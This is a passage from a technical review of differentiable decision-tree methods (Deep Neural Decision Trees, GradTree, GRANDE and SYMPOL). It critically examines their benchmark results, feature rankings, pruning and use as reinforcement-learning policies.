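| Connect-4* | 42 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| Image Segmentation* | 19 | 70.6 | 96.1 | 48.05 |
| Covertype* | 54 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 49.0 |

"Deep Neural Decision Trees" reports 5 wins for its model, 7 for the ordinary tree and 5 for the neural network. The counts for the new model and the network include a three-way tie on Iris. Counted the same way, the ordinary tree has 8 wins. The new model is the sole winner on two datasets, Titanic and Flight Delay, and it leads the network by 0.1 points on Flight Delay.

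The two neural models have identical scores on five datasets. On Iris both are perfect, but on the others an exact tie is odd, especially on Poker Hand and Covertype, which have more than a million and more than half a million rows. A likely explanation is that both models gave every test case the same answer, the commonest class. The class shares fit this:

- German Credit contains 700 good and 300 bad credits, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), so always answering "good" scores about 70%. Both models scored 70.5%.
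- In the nine-class version of the poker data, Cattral and Oppacher (2015), in *poker-hand*, have 513,701 hands of the commonest class among 1,025,000, or 50.12%. Both models scored 50.0%.
- OpenML, a public collection of datasets, has what appears to be a two-class version of Covertype with 297,711 rows in the larger class. If the other class is the commonest forest type, that type makes up 283,301 of the 581,012 rows, or 48.8%. Both models scored 49.0%.

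This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues report only accuracies, not individual predictions. If it is right, the two models that tied for first place on German Credit learned nothing about credit, and the ordinary tree came last because its predictions varied between applicants.

At least part of the problem with the poker result was in the training, not the limits of the grid. With one cut point per feature, the bins only separate high cards from low ones, which is a poor way to look for pairs, but the leaves can still express a rule that does better. If the cut point for every card lies between the sixth and seventh of the thirteen ranks, a hand with at least four of its five cards on the same side is more likely to contain exactly one pair than nothing. Predicting a pair for those hands and nothing for the rest would be right about 55% of the time.

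The network's perfect accuracy on Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict payment problems, looks suspiciously high. The inputs probably contained the answer. On the three remaining forest datasets, the ordinary tree was ahead by 11, 26 and 45 points, so above 12 features the design lost its readability without gaining accuracy.

Even a transparent model can mislead readers if the categories in its data are documented incorrectly. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the widely used version of the German Credit dataset has severe errors in its coding information, which explains what each category means. A rule learned from this dataset could predict well but describe the wrong group of applicants.

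### The re-test by GradTree's authors

In *GradTree*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) re-ran Deep Neural Decision Trees to compare it with their own method, which trains hard single-feature splits by gradient descent. They ran the official code on 16 datasets, each with at most 12 features, tuned the temperature and learning rate, and used hard splits for prediction. They repeated each test ten times, whereas the 2018 comparison gives single figures with no measure of spread.

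They measured performance with the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the proportion of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the proportion of the class's true members that the model identifies. The macro score averages F1 across classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. A model that classifies every German Credit applicant as good has an accuracy of 70% but a macro F1 of only 0.41, because it identifies none of the bad applicants.

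In a re-test by Marton and colleagues, the Deep Neural Decision Tree beat CART on 4 of 16 datasets and came last of five methods on 8. Its average score was 0.66, compared with 0.69 for CART. On Iris, where every method scored 100% in 2018, it averaged 0.87 and CART 0.94. It also lost its earlier lead on Titanic (0.726 against 0.738), although the two groups prepared that dataset differently. Marton and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and they allowed only one cut point per feature to keep the trees binary. But the original comparison used the same setting, and the differences from CART are mostly small. The re-test suggests that the method is slightly weaker than an ordinary tree.

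The models were also much larger. Marton and colleagues report sizes from 24 for four features to 4,120 for twelve, with an average of 887 on the nine two-class datasets, where CART averaged 35. On a rice-grain dataset, CART used a single test and scored 0.927, while the grid had a size of 142 and scored 0.919. Each reported size equals the number of leaves plus two bins per feature. As an ordinary tree, the twelve-feature model would have 8,191 nodes, about twice the reported figure.

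Marton and colleagues removed the empty branches from their own trees but did not prune the grids. They call pruning the grids non-trivial because cutting subtrees from the bottom up is not enough. Removing a feature is easy, however, if all its cut points lie outside the data, and with one cut point per feature, this halves the number of leaves. The design doesn't allow a test to be removed from only one part of the grid.

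Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more cut points and then levelled off, and they concluded that large models don't overfit. The re-test supports this conclusion on two-class problems. The model's score dropped by an average of 0.04 from training data to test data, while CART's dropped by 0.14 on the same nine datasets. But the model clearly overfits on the seven datasets with more classes, where its average drop was 0.24, though CART's was larger at 0.36. On one of the seven, which classifies types of glass, the model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.43.

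### Twenty lines of code

Yang and colleagues say the model takes about 20 lines of code in TensorFlow or PyTorch. This is plausible for the core, which only has to compute the bins, multiply them together and apply the leaf scores. An independent TensorFlow 2 version, *dndt.py* on GitHub, has 40 lines, some of which package it as a reusable layer.

Someone who only needs a tree for a table of data may not find the short code simpler, because they can call a library such as scikit-learn instead of writing an algorithm. Yang and colleagues got their ordinary tree this way. The short code is more useful for training a tree as part of a larger network, which CART doesn't allow. Yang and colleagues name this use as future work, and the later rule-learning network NeuRules uses the soft bin for its own conditions.

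The paper also shows that a GPU trains larger versions of the model much faster than a CPU. This advantage appears as the number of cut points grows, but more cut points also make the grid unreadable. In the re-test, training took between 3 and 58 seconds per dataset, while CART took about a hundredth of a second or less on each of the same 16 datasets.

### Cut points outside the data

Yang and colleagues call a cut point active if at least one row of the data falls on each side of it. When they raised the number of cut points per feature from 1 to 5 on four datasets, the proportion of active cut points generally fell. They describe the model as "somewhat self-regularising" because it leaves some of its parameters unused.

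The training loss measures only prediction error and does not penalize active cut points, whereas the L1 penalties used for oblique trees push weights to zero. A cut point outside the range of the data may have drifted there because the feature was useless, but it may also be stuck there, because a cut point far from every row gets almost no gradient.

Counting active cut points also misrepresents what the model uses. Two cut points with no data between them divide the data the same way as one, yet both count as active. A cut point inside the data has no effect if the leaves on its two sides make the same prediction. While the bins are soft, an inactive cut point can still have a large effect. Suppose one lies 0.02 above a feature's largest value and the temperature is 0.1. The upper bin's share is then 0.45 for the row with the largest value and 0.005 for a row 0.5 below it. This feature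 counts as switched off under the definition, but its values still change the predictions until the model is hardened.

### Ranking features by how often the model ignores them

If all of a feature's cut points are inactive, a hard tree ignores the feature. Yang and colleagues trained the model ten times on each of four datasets, with different random starting values and a different order of training batches, and counted how often it ignored each feature. They suggest that the more often a feature is ignored, the less important it is likely to be.

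On Haberman's data, which records whether breast cancer patients survived five years after surgery, the neural tree used only the number of affected lymph nodes in all ten runs, ignoring the patient's age and the year of the operation. The ordinary tree ranked age first and lymph nodes second. Kendall's tau measures the agreement of two rankings. It is the number of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here both rankings put nodes above year, but they put nodes and age in opposite orders, and the neural tree ties age and year, so tau is 0. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 on the other datasets.

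The ordinary tree's ranking isn't necessarily right. It adds up the impurity reductions from each feature's tests, and a tree that keeps splitting until its leaves are pure can find many small, accidental reductions in a feature with as many distinct values as age. Affected lymph nodes are a well-established sign of a worse outlook in breast cancer, so the new model's choice makes medical sense. The new model also did better than the ordinary tree on the test set, but its score is one of the suspicious ties with the network. If this tie has the same cause as the others, the model predicts the same outcome for every patient despite having an active cut point for lymph nodes.

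There is a more worrying explanation for the ranking. These datasets are old and well known, and the smallest value of each feature in its original units predicts quite well whether the model ignored it:

| Dataset | Feature | Smallest value | Runs that ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | petal width (cm) | 0.1 | 1 of 10 |
| Iris | petal length (cm) | 1.0 | 5 of 10 |
| Iris | sepal width (cm) | 2.0 | 9 of 10 |
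| Iris | sepal length (cm) | 4.3 | 10 of 10 |
| Haberman's | affected lymph nodes | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Haberman's | age | 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Haberman's | year of operation, from 1900 | 58 | 10 of 10 |
| Pima | age | 21 | 10 of 10 |
| Pima | each of seven others | 0 to 0.08 | 0 to 2 of 10 |

One would expect this pattern if the cut points started between 0 and 1 and the features kept their original units. Yang and colleagues give neither the starting values nor the scaling, so this too is an inference. With a cut point at 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the slope with respect to the cut point is 0.066 for a petal length of 1.0 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a sepal length of 4.3. For a patient aged 30, the slope is practically zero, so the cut point would stay where it started.

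On Iris and Haberman's data, relevance would produce much the same ranking, since petals separate the iris species better than sepals. The Pima results are harder to explain by relevance. The task there is to predict diabetes, and age is a known risk factor for type 2 diabetes, yet all ten runs ignored age and none ignored skin fold thickness. The same fault could also explain some of the tied accuracies. If every cut point lies outside the range of the data, all rows fall into one leaf, and the best the model can do is predict the most common class. Rescaling every feature to the same range and repeating the ten runs would settle the question.

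Even without this problem, ten runs give only a coarse ranking. Five of the eight Pima features and five of the ten Titanic features were never ignored, so the method can't rank the features that presumably matter most. The widest gap on Titanic is between features ignored in no runs and one ignored in four. If two features were equally likely to be ignored, and were ignored four times in total over ten runs, all four times would involve the same feature about 9% of the time.

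### Checking a ranking against a known answer

For most real data, nobody knows which features are relevant, so a ranking that looks sensible may just match what the reader already believed. A fairer test uses data with a known rule, and Poker Hand comes close because the rules of poker determine the class exactly. All five cards play the same part, so a sound method should give their ranks equal relevance. It should also avoid scoring the cards one at a time, since a single card gives almost no information about the hand. The dataset's listing by Cattral and Oppacher includes a one-test decision tree that was wrong half the time and agreed with the true classes no more often than expected by chance. Yang and colleagues didn't report which poker features their model ignored.

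A smaller case can be worked out by hand. Suppose two unrelated features both range from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 whenever the first exceeds 0.5. The second is pure noise. Let a be the share of the first feature's upper bin and b the share of the second's. A model that has learned the rule gives a score of 1 to the two leaves where the first feature is high and 0 to the other two, so it predicts

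$$a(1-b) + ab = a$$

The position of the noise feature's cut point doesn't affect the prediction, so moving it doesn't change the loss, and gradient descent doesn't push it outside the range of the data. A cut point that starts within that range will probably stay there, although it may move early in training, before the leaf scores settle. The model then predicts perfectly, but the relevance measure gives the noise feature the same score as the feature that determines the outcome.

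Correlated features, like income and balance in the loan example, cause the opposite error. If a third feature were an exact copy of the first, and half the runs ignored the original while half ignored the copy, each would look only moderately relevant, although together they fully determine the output. In Iris, petal length and petal width have a correlation of about 0.96. Five of the ten runs ignored petal length, and someone who had trained only one of those five models might have concluded that petal length is unrelated to species.

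An ignored feature still has no effect on a hard tree's decisions, which is useful to a bank that has to show it doesn't use an applicant's age. To test whether a feature matters for the outcome, one can remove it, retrain and measure how much accuracy falls. Correlated features have to be removed together. If two features are identical, the retrained model can use either one, so accuracy falls only when both are removed.

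## GradTree: hard single-feature splits trained by gradient descent

Deep Neural Decision Trees test every feature because gradient descent can't easily choose between features, and the result is a grid. In GradTree, Marton and colleagues fix the depth of the tree and use gradient descent to learn which feature each node tests, its threshold and what each leaf predicts. Every prediction during training comes from an ordinary hard tree with single-feature splits. The model therefore doesn't need to be hardened afterwards, and the written-out tree always agrees with the trained one.

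### The tree as a sum over leaves

A tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves. Let r be the result of the root test, a the result of the test on its "yes" side and b the result of the test on its "no" side, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. With leaf scores λ₁ to λ₄, the output is

$$\hat{y} = ra\,\lambda_1 + r(1-a)\,\lambda_2 + (1-r)b\,\lambda_3 + (1-r)(1-b)\,\lambda_4$$

Each product of test results represents one path through the tree, and exactly one product equals 1 for any input. A deeper tree has more products, and they are longer. Backpropagation can pass through a sum over these products, but it needs a usable gradient for each test and each choice of feature.

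GradTree stores two matrices, each with a row for every node and a column for every feature. The first holds feature scores, and each node tests the feature with the highest score in its row. The second holds a separate threshold for each feature, because a good threshold for one feature, such as balance, is useless for another, such as age. If a node switches from balance to age and back, its old balance threshold is still stored.

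The drawback is the large number of parameters. On Spambase, a collection of emails with 57 features, the tuned tree had a depth of 10 and so 1,023 tests. Its two matrices held 116,622 numbers, but a finished tree of that depth uses only 2,046 of them.

### One applicant, forward and backward

Suppose the bank is training this tree, where a positive score means approval:

```
balance at least 15,000?
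  yes: age at least 26?
         yes: score 2
         no:  score -1
  no:  existing loan?
         yes: score -2
         no:  score -1
```

GradTree stores one score per class in each leaf, but with two classes only the difference matters. Balances are again in units of 10,000 and ages in units of ten years. The root's rows in the two matrices look like this:

| Feature | Score | Share after entmax | Hard choice | Stored threshold |
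|---|---|---|---|---|
| existing loan | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| balance | 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.5 |
| age | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.5 |

Like a softmax, entmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1, but it can give a feature a share of exactly 0. Its usual version halves the scores, subtracts the same number from each, replaces negative results with 0 and squares the rest. The number subtracted, here 0.089, is the one that makes the shares add up to 1. A softmax would have given the loan a share of 3.5%. Marton and colleagues use entmax because sparse shares are closer to the tree's eventual choice of a single feature.

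In this example, the bank should approve a 30-year-old applicant with no loan and a balance of 12,000. At the root, the balance is 0.3 below the threshold. The sigmoid of −0.3 is 0.43, which rounds to 0, so the answer is "no". At the next node, the loan feature is 0.5 below its threshold. The sigmoid is 0.38, so the answer is again "no". The applicant lands in a leaf with a score of −1, which gives a 27% probability of approval, so the tree wrongly denies the application.

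The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator twice. It skips the rounding, so each test has the slope of its sigmoid, and it skips the hard choice, so the feature scores have the slope of entmax. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. With a step size of 0.1, the following things happen:

- The score of the leaf that the applicant reached rises from −1 to −0.927.
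- A "yes" at the root would have led to the leaf with score 2, which is 3 higher. The sigmoid's slope is 0.244, so the slope of the loss with respect to the root's threshold is 0.73 × 3 × 0.244 = 0.54. The threshold falls from 15,000 to 14,464.
- The root's stored age test, "at least 25", would have sent this applicant to the better side. Age therefore gains on balance: its score rises from 1 to 1.012, while the score for balance falls from 2 to 1.988.
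- The threshold on the loan feature rises from 0.5 to 0.517, which changes no decision.

If the gradients from enough applicants push in the same direction, age's share exceeds balance's and the root switches to testing age. The root can't switch to the existing loan for now, because a feature with a share of 0 gets no gradient at that node. The stored age threshold also doesn't change until the root tests age, so a node that switches to a feature for the first time starts with a random threshold.

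Training on this applicant does not change the age test on the "yes" side of the tree or the other three leaves. In a soft tree, the applicant would have influenced every node.

Implementing GradTree from the paper requires care with signs. The printed procedure subtracts the input from the threshold, while the formula subtracts the threshold from the input, so the two send the same input down opposite branches. The printed training loop also adds the gradient of the loss when it should subtract it.

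### What greedy splitting misses

GradTree produced the heart-attack tree in the first section that splits first on fluid around the heart instead of wall motion. The tree comes from the Echocardiogram dataset.

An invented example shows why that order can be better. Suppose 90 patients divide evenly into low, middle and high wall-motion scores, and half of each group has fluid. All patients with low scores survive and all with high scores die. In the middle group, those with fluid die and the others survive. The starting Gini impurity is 0.5. Testing for fluid lowers it only to 0.44, but separating the high scores from the rest lowers it to 0.25, so CART makes that split first. If trees are limited to two levels of tests, CART's tree then misclassifies 15 patients whatever it tests next, while a tree that tests for fluid first can classify all 90 correctly. CART misses that tree because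 it scores each split without considering the splits that follow.

On the real data, GradTree's average macro F1 score was 0.658 and CART's was 0.555. The dataset has only 132 patients, so each test set has about 26, of whom about five belong to the smaller class. The difference over ten trials is about two standard errors, if one treats the trials as independent.

These scores are also problematic as evidence against greedy splitting. CART fitted the training data much better than GradTree, scoring 0.981 against 0.827, but it should have fitted them worse if the greedy order had kept it from finding a good tree. Its trouble here was mostly overfitting. The trees in this comparison were also larger than a two-level example, averaging 36 nodes for CART and 43 for GradTree.

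### Results on 36 datasets

Besides re-testing Deep Neural Decision Trees, Marton and colleagues compared GradTree with three other kinds of hard single-feature tree. They used DL8.5 for optimal trees, which searches systematically for the tree with the fewest training errors. DL8.5 accepts only yes-or-no features, so they split each numerical feature into five bins. They limited the trees to depth 4 because deeper searches took too long. They used GeneticTree for genetic trees, which mutates and recombines a population of trees and penalises large ones.

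| | GradTree | CART | Optimal | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, 22 two-class datasets | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.671 |
| Macro F1, 14 datasets with more classes | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.634 (13 datasets) | 0.546 |
| Drop from training to test, two classes | 0.051 | 0.183 | 0.202 | 0.204 |
| Drop from training to test, more classes | 0.174 | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.258 |
| Nodes, two classes | 54 | 67 | 28 | 7 |
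| Nodes, more classes | 86 | 76 | 29 | 20 |
| Training time in seconds, two classes | 45 | 0.03 | 23 | 14 |

GradTree beat CART on 14 of 22 two-class datasets but only 5 of 14 multi-class ones. Marton and colleagues attribute the weaker multi-class results to GradTree's matrices, which need more parameters per node as the number of features grows and more per leaf as the number of classes grows. The multi-class comparison may also understate CART's performance, because CART averaged 0.738 on those datasets with its default settings and scored lower after tuning.

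The overfitting on Echocardiogram was typical. GradTree's training score was higher than CART's on only 3 of the 36 datasets. I think gradient descent probably limits how closely the trees fit the training data, rather than finding better-fitting trees that CART's greedy search misses. Early stopping is part of the reason, since GradTree held back a fifth of its training data and stopped when its score on that fifth no longer improved. A CART tree pruned on held-back data, as RIPPER prunes its rules, would have been a useful comparison.

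GradTree took over a thousand times as long to train as CART on the two-class datasets, not counting the three random restarts it uses to avoid bad starting values. It still finished within 30 seconds on most datasets. DL8.5 was faster on small datasets but took 830 seconds on satellite images with 36 features, and had returned no result after an hour on a set of DNA sequences.

Marton and colleagues also tried replacing the straight-through choice of features. Annealing, which starts with a blend of features and gradually narrows it to one, averaged 0.759 on two-class problems, only 0.012 below GradTree. On problems with more classes, it was 0.098 below. Another variant, the straight-through Gumbel softmax, adds random noise to the scores before choosing. It reached only 0.569 on two-class problems and 0.297 on those with more classes, perhaps because the nodes below the root are hard to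 train when the root's feature keeps changing at random.

### Removing branches after training

The sum over leaves requires a complete tree, in which every path from root to leaf has the same length. The tuned trees had depths of 7 to 10, so they contained 255 to 2,047 nodes. After training, Marton and colleagues send the training data through the tree once and remove every branch that no row reaches.

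On the two-class datasets, this cut the average tree from about 1,080 nodes to 54, a reduction of 95%. On datasets with more classes, the average fell from about 880 nodes to 86. The largest reduction was on the voting records of members of the US Congress, from 2,047 nodes to between five and six, of which about two are tests.

Some of the removed branches are redundant. If a path requires a balance of at least 15,000 and a later node tests whether the balance is at least 10,000, no applicant can take the "no" branch, so cutting it can't change a prediction.

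Other branches can be reached but contain no training data. The Titanic dataset has 891 passengers, and about 570 remain for training after the test and validation data are set aside. The complete tree has 1,024 leaves, so at least 450 must be empty, but a new passenger could still reach some of them. Pruning sends that passenger to a neighbouring branch, where the prediction may be different. Marton and colleagues report tree sizes but not how many predictions changed.

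Pruning can change a prediction without making it worse. Each training input updates the scores of only the leaf it reaches, so a leaf that was empty throughout training still has its random starting scores. Sending the passenger to a leaf trained on real passengers is probably an improvement. As with hardened rules, though, the bank has to run the pruned tree itself.

Unlike the bridge tree's pruning, this pruning doesn't merge two leaves that predict the same class, so a feature can still appear in a test that never changes the decision. A list of the features in the tree could then include some that the tree doesn't rely on.

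The tests may also be hard to read because Marton and colleagues transformed the data before training. They replaced each category, such as an occupation, with the average outcome of the other rows in that category, and reshaped every feature to follow a bell curve. Readers can convert a threshold on age back into years, but to understand a test such as "occupation at least 0.3", they need a list of the occupations on each side of the threshold.

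### GRANDE: a thousand trees and a weight for each input

A single tree is often less accurate than an ensemble, which combines many trees. The usual ensembles, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *GRANDE* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) instead trains up to 1,024 GradTree-style trees together by gradient descent. Each tree uses only some of the features and rows.

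They also replace the sigmoid in the backward pass with a softsign:

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z}{1+|z|} + 1\right)$$

Its slope at the threshold is 0.5, twice the sigmoid's. At a distance of 10, the slope is still 0.004, about 90 times the sigmoid's, so inputs far from a threshold can still move the threshold. Across 19 datasets, the change raised macro F1 by about 0.011 on average.

More unusually, GRANDE weights its trees differently for each input. Each leaf has a weight as well as a prediction, and GRANDE applies a softmax to the weights of the leaves that the input reaches across all the trees. Suppose an applicant reaches leaves with weights of 2, 0 and −1 in three trees, and these leaves predict approval with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The softmax converts the weights into shares of 84%, 11% and 4%, which gives a combined prediction of 0.80. Equal shares would give 0.53.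 Another applicant reaches different leaves, so a different tree may have the largest share.

Using leaf weights instead of one fixed weight per tree raised macro F1 by about 0.021 on average. Nearly half of this gain came from one dataset, Madelon, where the score rose from 0.606 to 0.803.

### The phishing case

Marton and colleagues argue that these weights make individual predictions readable. Their example is a dataset of 11,055 websites, some of them set up for phishing. A prefix or suffix added to the domain name is a strong sign of phishing. For one website with this sign, a single tree of depth 2 received 94% of the weight in an ensemble of 1,024 trees. If every tree outputs a probability and this one gave at least 0.54, the other 1,023 together could not have reversed the decision.

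The GRANDE paper checked the explanation with Anchors, a tool that varies an input and looks for conditions under which a model almost always keeps its prediction. Anchors found the same single condition for GRANDE, but explaining the same website required longer rules for XGBoost, CatBoost and NODE, a soft-tree ensemble.

This is good evidence of which feature mattered for one website's prediction, something a ranking over the whole dataset can't provide. But the 94% weight depends on the leaves the website reached in all the other trees, so a change in another feature could shift the weight to a different tree.

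The rest of the dataset is harder to interpret. No tree had the highest weight for more than 18% of the websites. About 117 trees had the highest weight for at least one website, and the highest-weighted trees had 5.6 tests on average, so checking just the main reason behind every prediction would mean reading about 650 tests. In return, GRANDE made far fewer errors than a single CART tree on the 2,211 test websites, 71 compared with 184. XGBoost made 78.

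On two other datasets, one about employees' access rights at Amazon and the other, Adult, about people's incomes, readers can learn almost nothing about the features from the weights. In both, one tree had the largest weight for about 90% of the inputs, but the leading trees had an average of only 0.24 tests on the Amazon data and 0.36 on Adult. Most of them had no tests and gave every input the same prediction. The differences between the predictions for different people must then come from trees with less weight, so someone who read only the top tree would miss them.

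### GRANDE on recent benchmarks

In its first evaluation, GRANDE had the best macro F1 score on 10 of 19 two-class datasets. It averaged 0.807, compared with 0.801 for CatBoost and 0.792 for XGBoost. CatBoost ranked slightly higher than GRANDE on balanced accuracy. Marton and colleagues tuned 11 settings for GRANDE but only three or four for the other methods. GRANDE took an average of 47 seconds to train, compared with 3.7 for CatBoost and 0.2 for XGBoost.

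*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, rates models by Elo, a score computed from head-to-head results. At its launch, the leaders were two neural networks, RealMLP (1569) and TabM (1552), followed by the tree ensemble LightGBM (1532). GRANDE was not in the launch comparison. By September 2026, the leaders were TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2, according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026). Both are large networks pretrained on many other tables, and neither can be written out as a short list of rules.

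GRANDE's developer asked to add it to the TabArena benchmark in December 2025. The request, *Add GRANDE method for TabArena benchmarking* (s-marton, 2025), reported strong results for two-class problems and weak ones for problems with more classes. Another contributor noticed that two charts were mislabeled, and the weak results were actually for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. A maintainer's first re-run, which tried fewer settings and had a one-hour limit, gave slightly worse results and revealed another problem with the default settings for regression. The developer and maintainer then agreed to repackage the code before a full run, so GRANDE had no official rank when the discussion ended.

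Other large comparisons add little. *OmniTabBench* (2026) uses XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost to represent tree ensembles. The documentation of TALENT, a toolbox for tabular data, lists GRANDE as a "tree-mimic model". *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024), which covers 300 datasets, found that tree-mimic methods often overfit. That finding covers the whole family, including soft trees, and contrasts with how little the single GradTree overfitted on two-class data.

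## SYMPOL: decision trees that control an agent

A decision tree can serve as a policy, a rule that maps whatever an agent currently observes to an action, as the bridge tree does when it chooses between repair and maintenance. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives rewards. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Nobody supplies the correct action for each situation, so CART has no labels from which to compute impurity. Policy-gradient methods don't need labels, because they make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but they do need a policy that gradient descent can train. GradTree makes decision trees trainable in this way, and *SYMPOL* (Marton, Vogt and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train hard trees with single-feature splits as policies.

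### Three ways to get a tree policy

The most common way to get a decision tree that controls an agent is to train an ordinary network, record what it does, and fit a tree to the recordings. This turns the task into classification, which greedy methods can handle. But the tree's mistakes affect which situations the agent faces later. Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the network in 99% of the recorded situations. In an episode of 200 steps, it will choose a different action about twice, and the first of these may lead the agent into a situation that the recordings don't cover.

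VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this problem. It runs the tree, looks up the network's action in each situation the tree reached, adds these situations and actions to the data, and fits a new tree. Situations where a wrong action does more harm get more weight. According to Marton and colleagues, VIPER's trees have about 1,000 nodes and are meant for systematic verification, not for reading. They found that VIPER did about as well as plain copying when the trees had to be small.

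Another way is to train a soft tree by reinforcement learning and harden it afterwards. The bridge tree kept its weighted sums when it was frozen, but the version of hardening that SYMPOL competes with also reduces every test to one feature. Marton gives the root test of a soft tree for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

$$\sigma(-1.14\,\text{position} - 0.30\,\text{speed} + 0.94\,\text{pole angle} + 0.11\,\text{pole speed} + 0.99)$$

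Keeping only the largest weight turns this into the hard test "cart position below 0.87". Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is 0.2 radians off vertical, falling at 2 radians per second. The soft test's output is 0.80 if the pole is falling to one side and 0.64 if to the other. The hard test is true in both cases because it depends only on the cart's position.

SYMPOL avoids both conversions by training the hard tree directly. Each leaf holds a probability for each action. If the action is a number, such as how hard to push, the leaf holds an average value, and SYMPOL also learns how much to vary around it. Evolutionary search and integer programming can also produce hard tree policies, but they need their own training procedures, while SYMPOL's tree replaces the network in an existing training procedure.

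### Keeping a hard tree stable

That existing procedure, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. If the critic predicts 150 and an action leads to 160, the action was 10 better than expected, and PPO raises its probability. To prevent abrupt changes, PPO's objective gives no added benefit for changing a probability by more than a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, there is no added benefit to raising an action's probability from 0.5 to above 0.6 in one round of updates.

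This works well for networks, where a small change in the weights usually changes the probabilities only slightly. In a hard tree, a small change in one feature score can switch the feature at the root and send half of all situations to different leaves, with completely different probabilities. The agent then collects its next batch of experience with the changed tree, so a bad switch also spoils the training data. Marton and colleagues made four main changes to keep this under control:

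- **Growing rollouts.** A rollout is the experience that the agent collects between updates. Training starts with short rollouts, which allow many quick changes while the policy is still poor, and doubles their length in stages until they are 128 times as long. A rollout of 128 steps thus grows to 16,384. The printed formula has a fraction upside down and would shrink the rollouts if someone implemented it literally.
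- **Gradient accumulation.** The algorithm adds up the gradients from several batches of 64 steps before it changes the tree, which has the effect of a larger batch without the extra memory. The number of batches grows along with the rollouts, so the gradients become steadier as training goes on.
- **Weight decay on some parameters.** Weight decay pulls parameters towards 0 at every update. SYMPOL applies it to the feature scores and the leaves but not to the thresholds. If the scores for balance and age are 2 and 1, shrinking both by 10% leaves balance ahead but makes it easier for age to overtake it later. Shrinking a threshold of 15,000 by 10% would simply change the rule.
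- **An ordinary network as critic.** Only the actor has to be readable, because nobody needs the critic after training.

They then removed the changes one at a time. The last column shows the average reward over five tasks, with each task's rewards first rescaled so that the best version on that task scores 1 and poor ones score close to 0.

| Version | CartPole | LunarLander | Rescaled average |
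|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SYMPOL | 500 | −57 | 0.99 |
| No weight decay | 416 | −97 | 0.87 |
| Rollouts of fixed length | 456 | −178 | 0.60 |
| Batches of fixed size | 499 | −321 | 0.37 |
| Critic built like the actor | 136 | −277 | 0.08 |

Using a neural network as the critic matters most by far. A tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, so as a critic it can predict at most 128 different values, and every error in those predictions distorts the actor's training. SYMPOL therefore still needs a neural network for training, though not for running the policy.

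SYMPOL took an average of 29 seconds to train for a million steps, compared with 24 for a network policy. The difference is small because the simulation takes up most of the time in both cases, so it hardly matters here that GradTree trains more slowly than CART.

### Reward before and after conversion

Marton and colleagues compared the approaches on five standard control tasks. The agent has to balance a pole, swing up a two-part arm (Acrobot), land a spacecraft (LunarLander), get a weak car up a hill (MountainCar, with continuous actions) and hold a pendulum upright. They trained each policy five times and tested it in five episodes after each training run. The table shows the trained model's reward in validation episodes before each arrow and the readable tree's reward in test episodes after it. Higher rewards are better. The trees copied from the network have a maximum depth of 5 or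 8.

| Task | Network, test | SYMPOL | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −79 → −80 | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −9 → −57 | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 87 → 94 | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −305 → −323 | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 |
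| Average nodes | | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 16.5 |

Hardening reduced performance the most. The soft tree balanced the pole for the full time, but the hardened tree dropped it after about a quarter of that time. Copying worked well on MountainCar and Acrobot but badly on LunarLander and Pendulum, even with almost 300 nodes.

SYMPOL has no conversion step that could reduce its performance. Its drop from −9 to −57 on LunarLander is a difference between validation and test episodes for the same policy, and the unconverted network also dropped, from 256 to 241. Pruning doesn't change SYMPOL's decisions because it removes a branch only if an earlier test already determines the result or if the threshold lies outside the range that the environment allows. This is safer than GradTree's pruning on tabular data, which removes every branch that no training row reaches. SYMPOL's pruning still reduced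 the trees from 255 nodes to about 50.

Marton and colleagues summarize the losses with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results. It averages 3.4 and 2.5 for the copies, 3.1 for the hardened trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. These averages are less informative than the rewards because a single value of 13.1, on Pendulum, raises the depth-5 average. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because its values of 0.47 on Pendulum and −1.04 on MountainCar offset each other.

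SYMPOL avoids the conversion loss, but its trees still did worse than a network on some tasks. On LunarLander, where an average score of 200 counts as solving the task, the network landed well but SYMPOL's trees averaged −57. They were also clearly behind the network on Pendulum. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that single-feature splits may not suit tasks governed by physics, where the right action depends smoothly on several quantities at once. The trees did much better in grid worlds, where a split can check whether a certain object is in a certain square. In one grid with lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.953 and the network 0.760.

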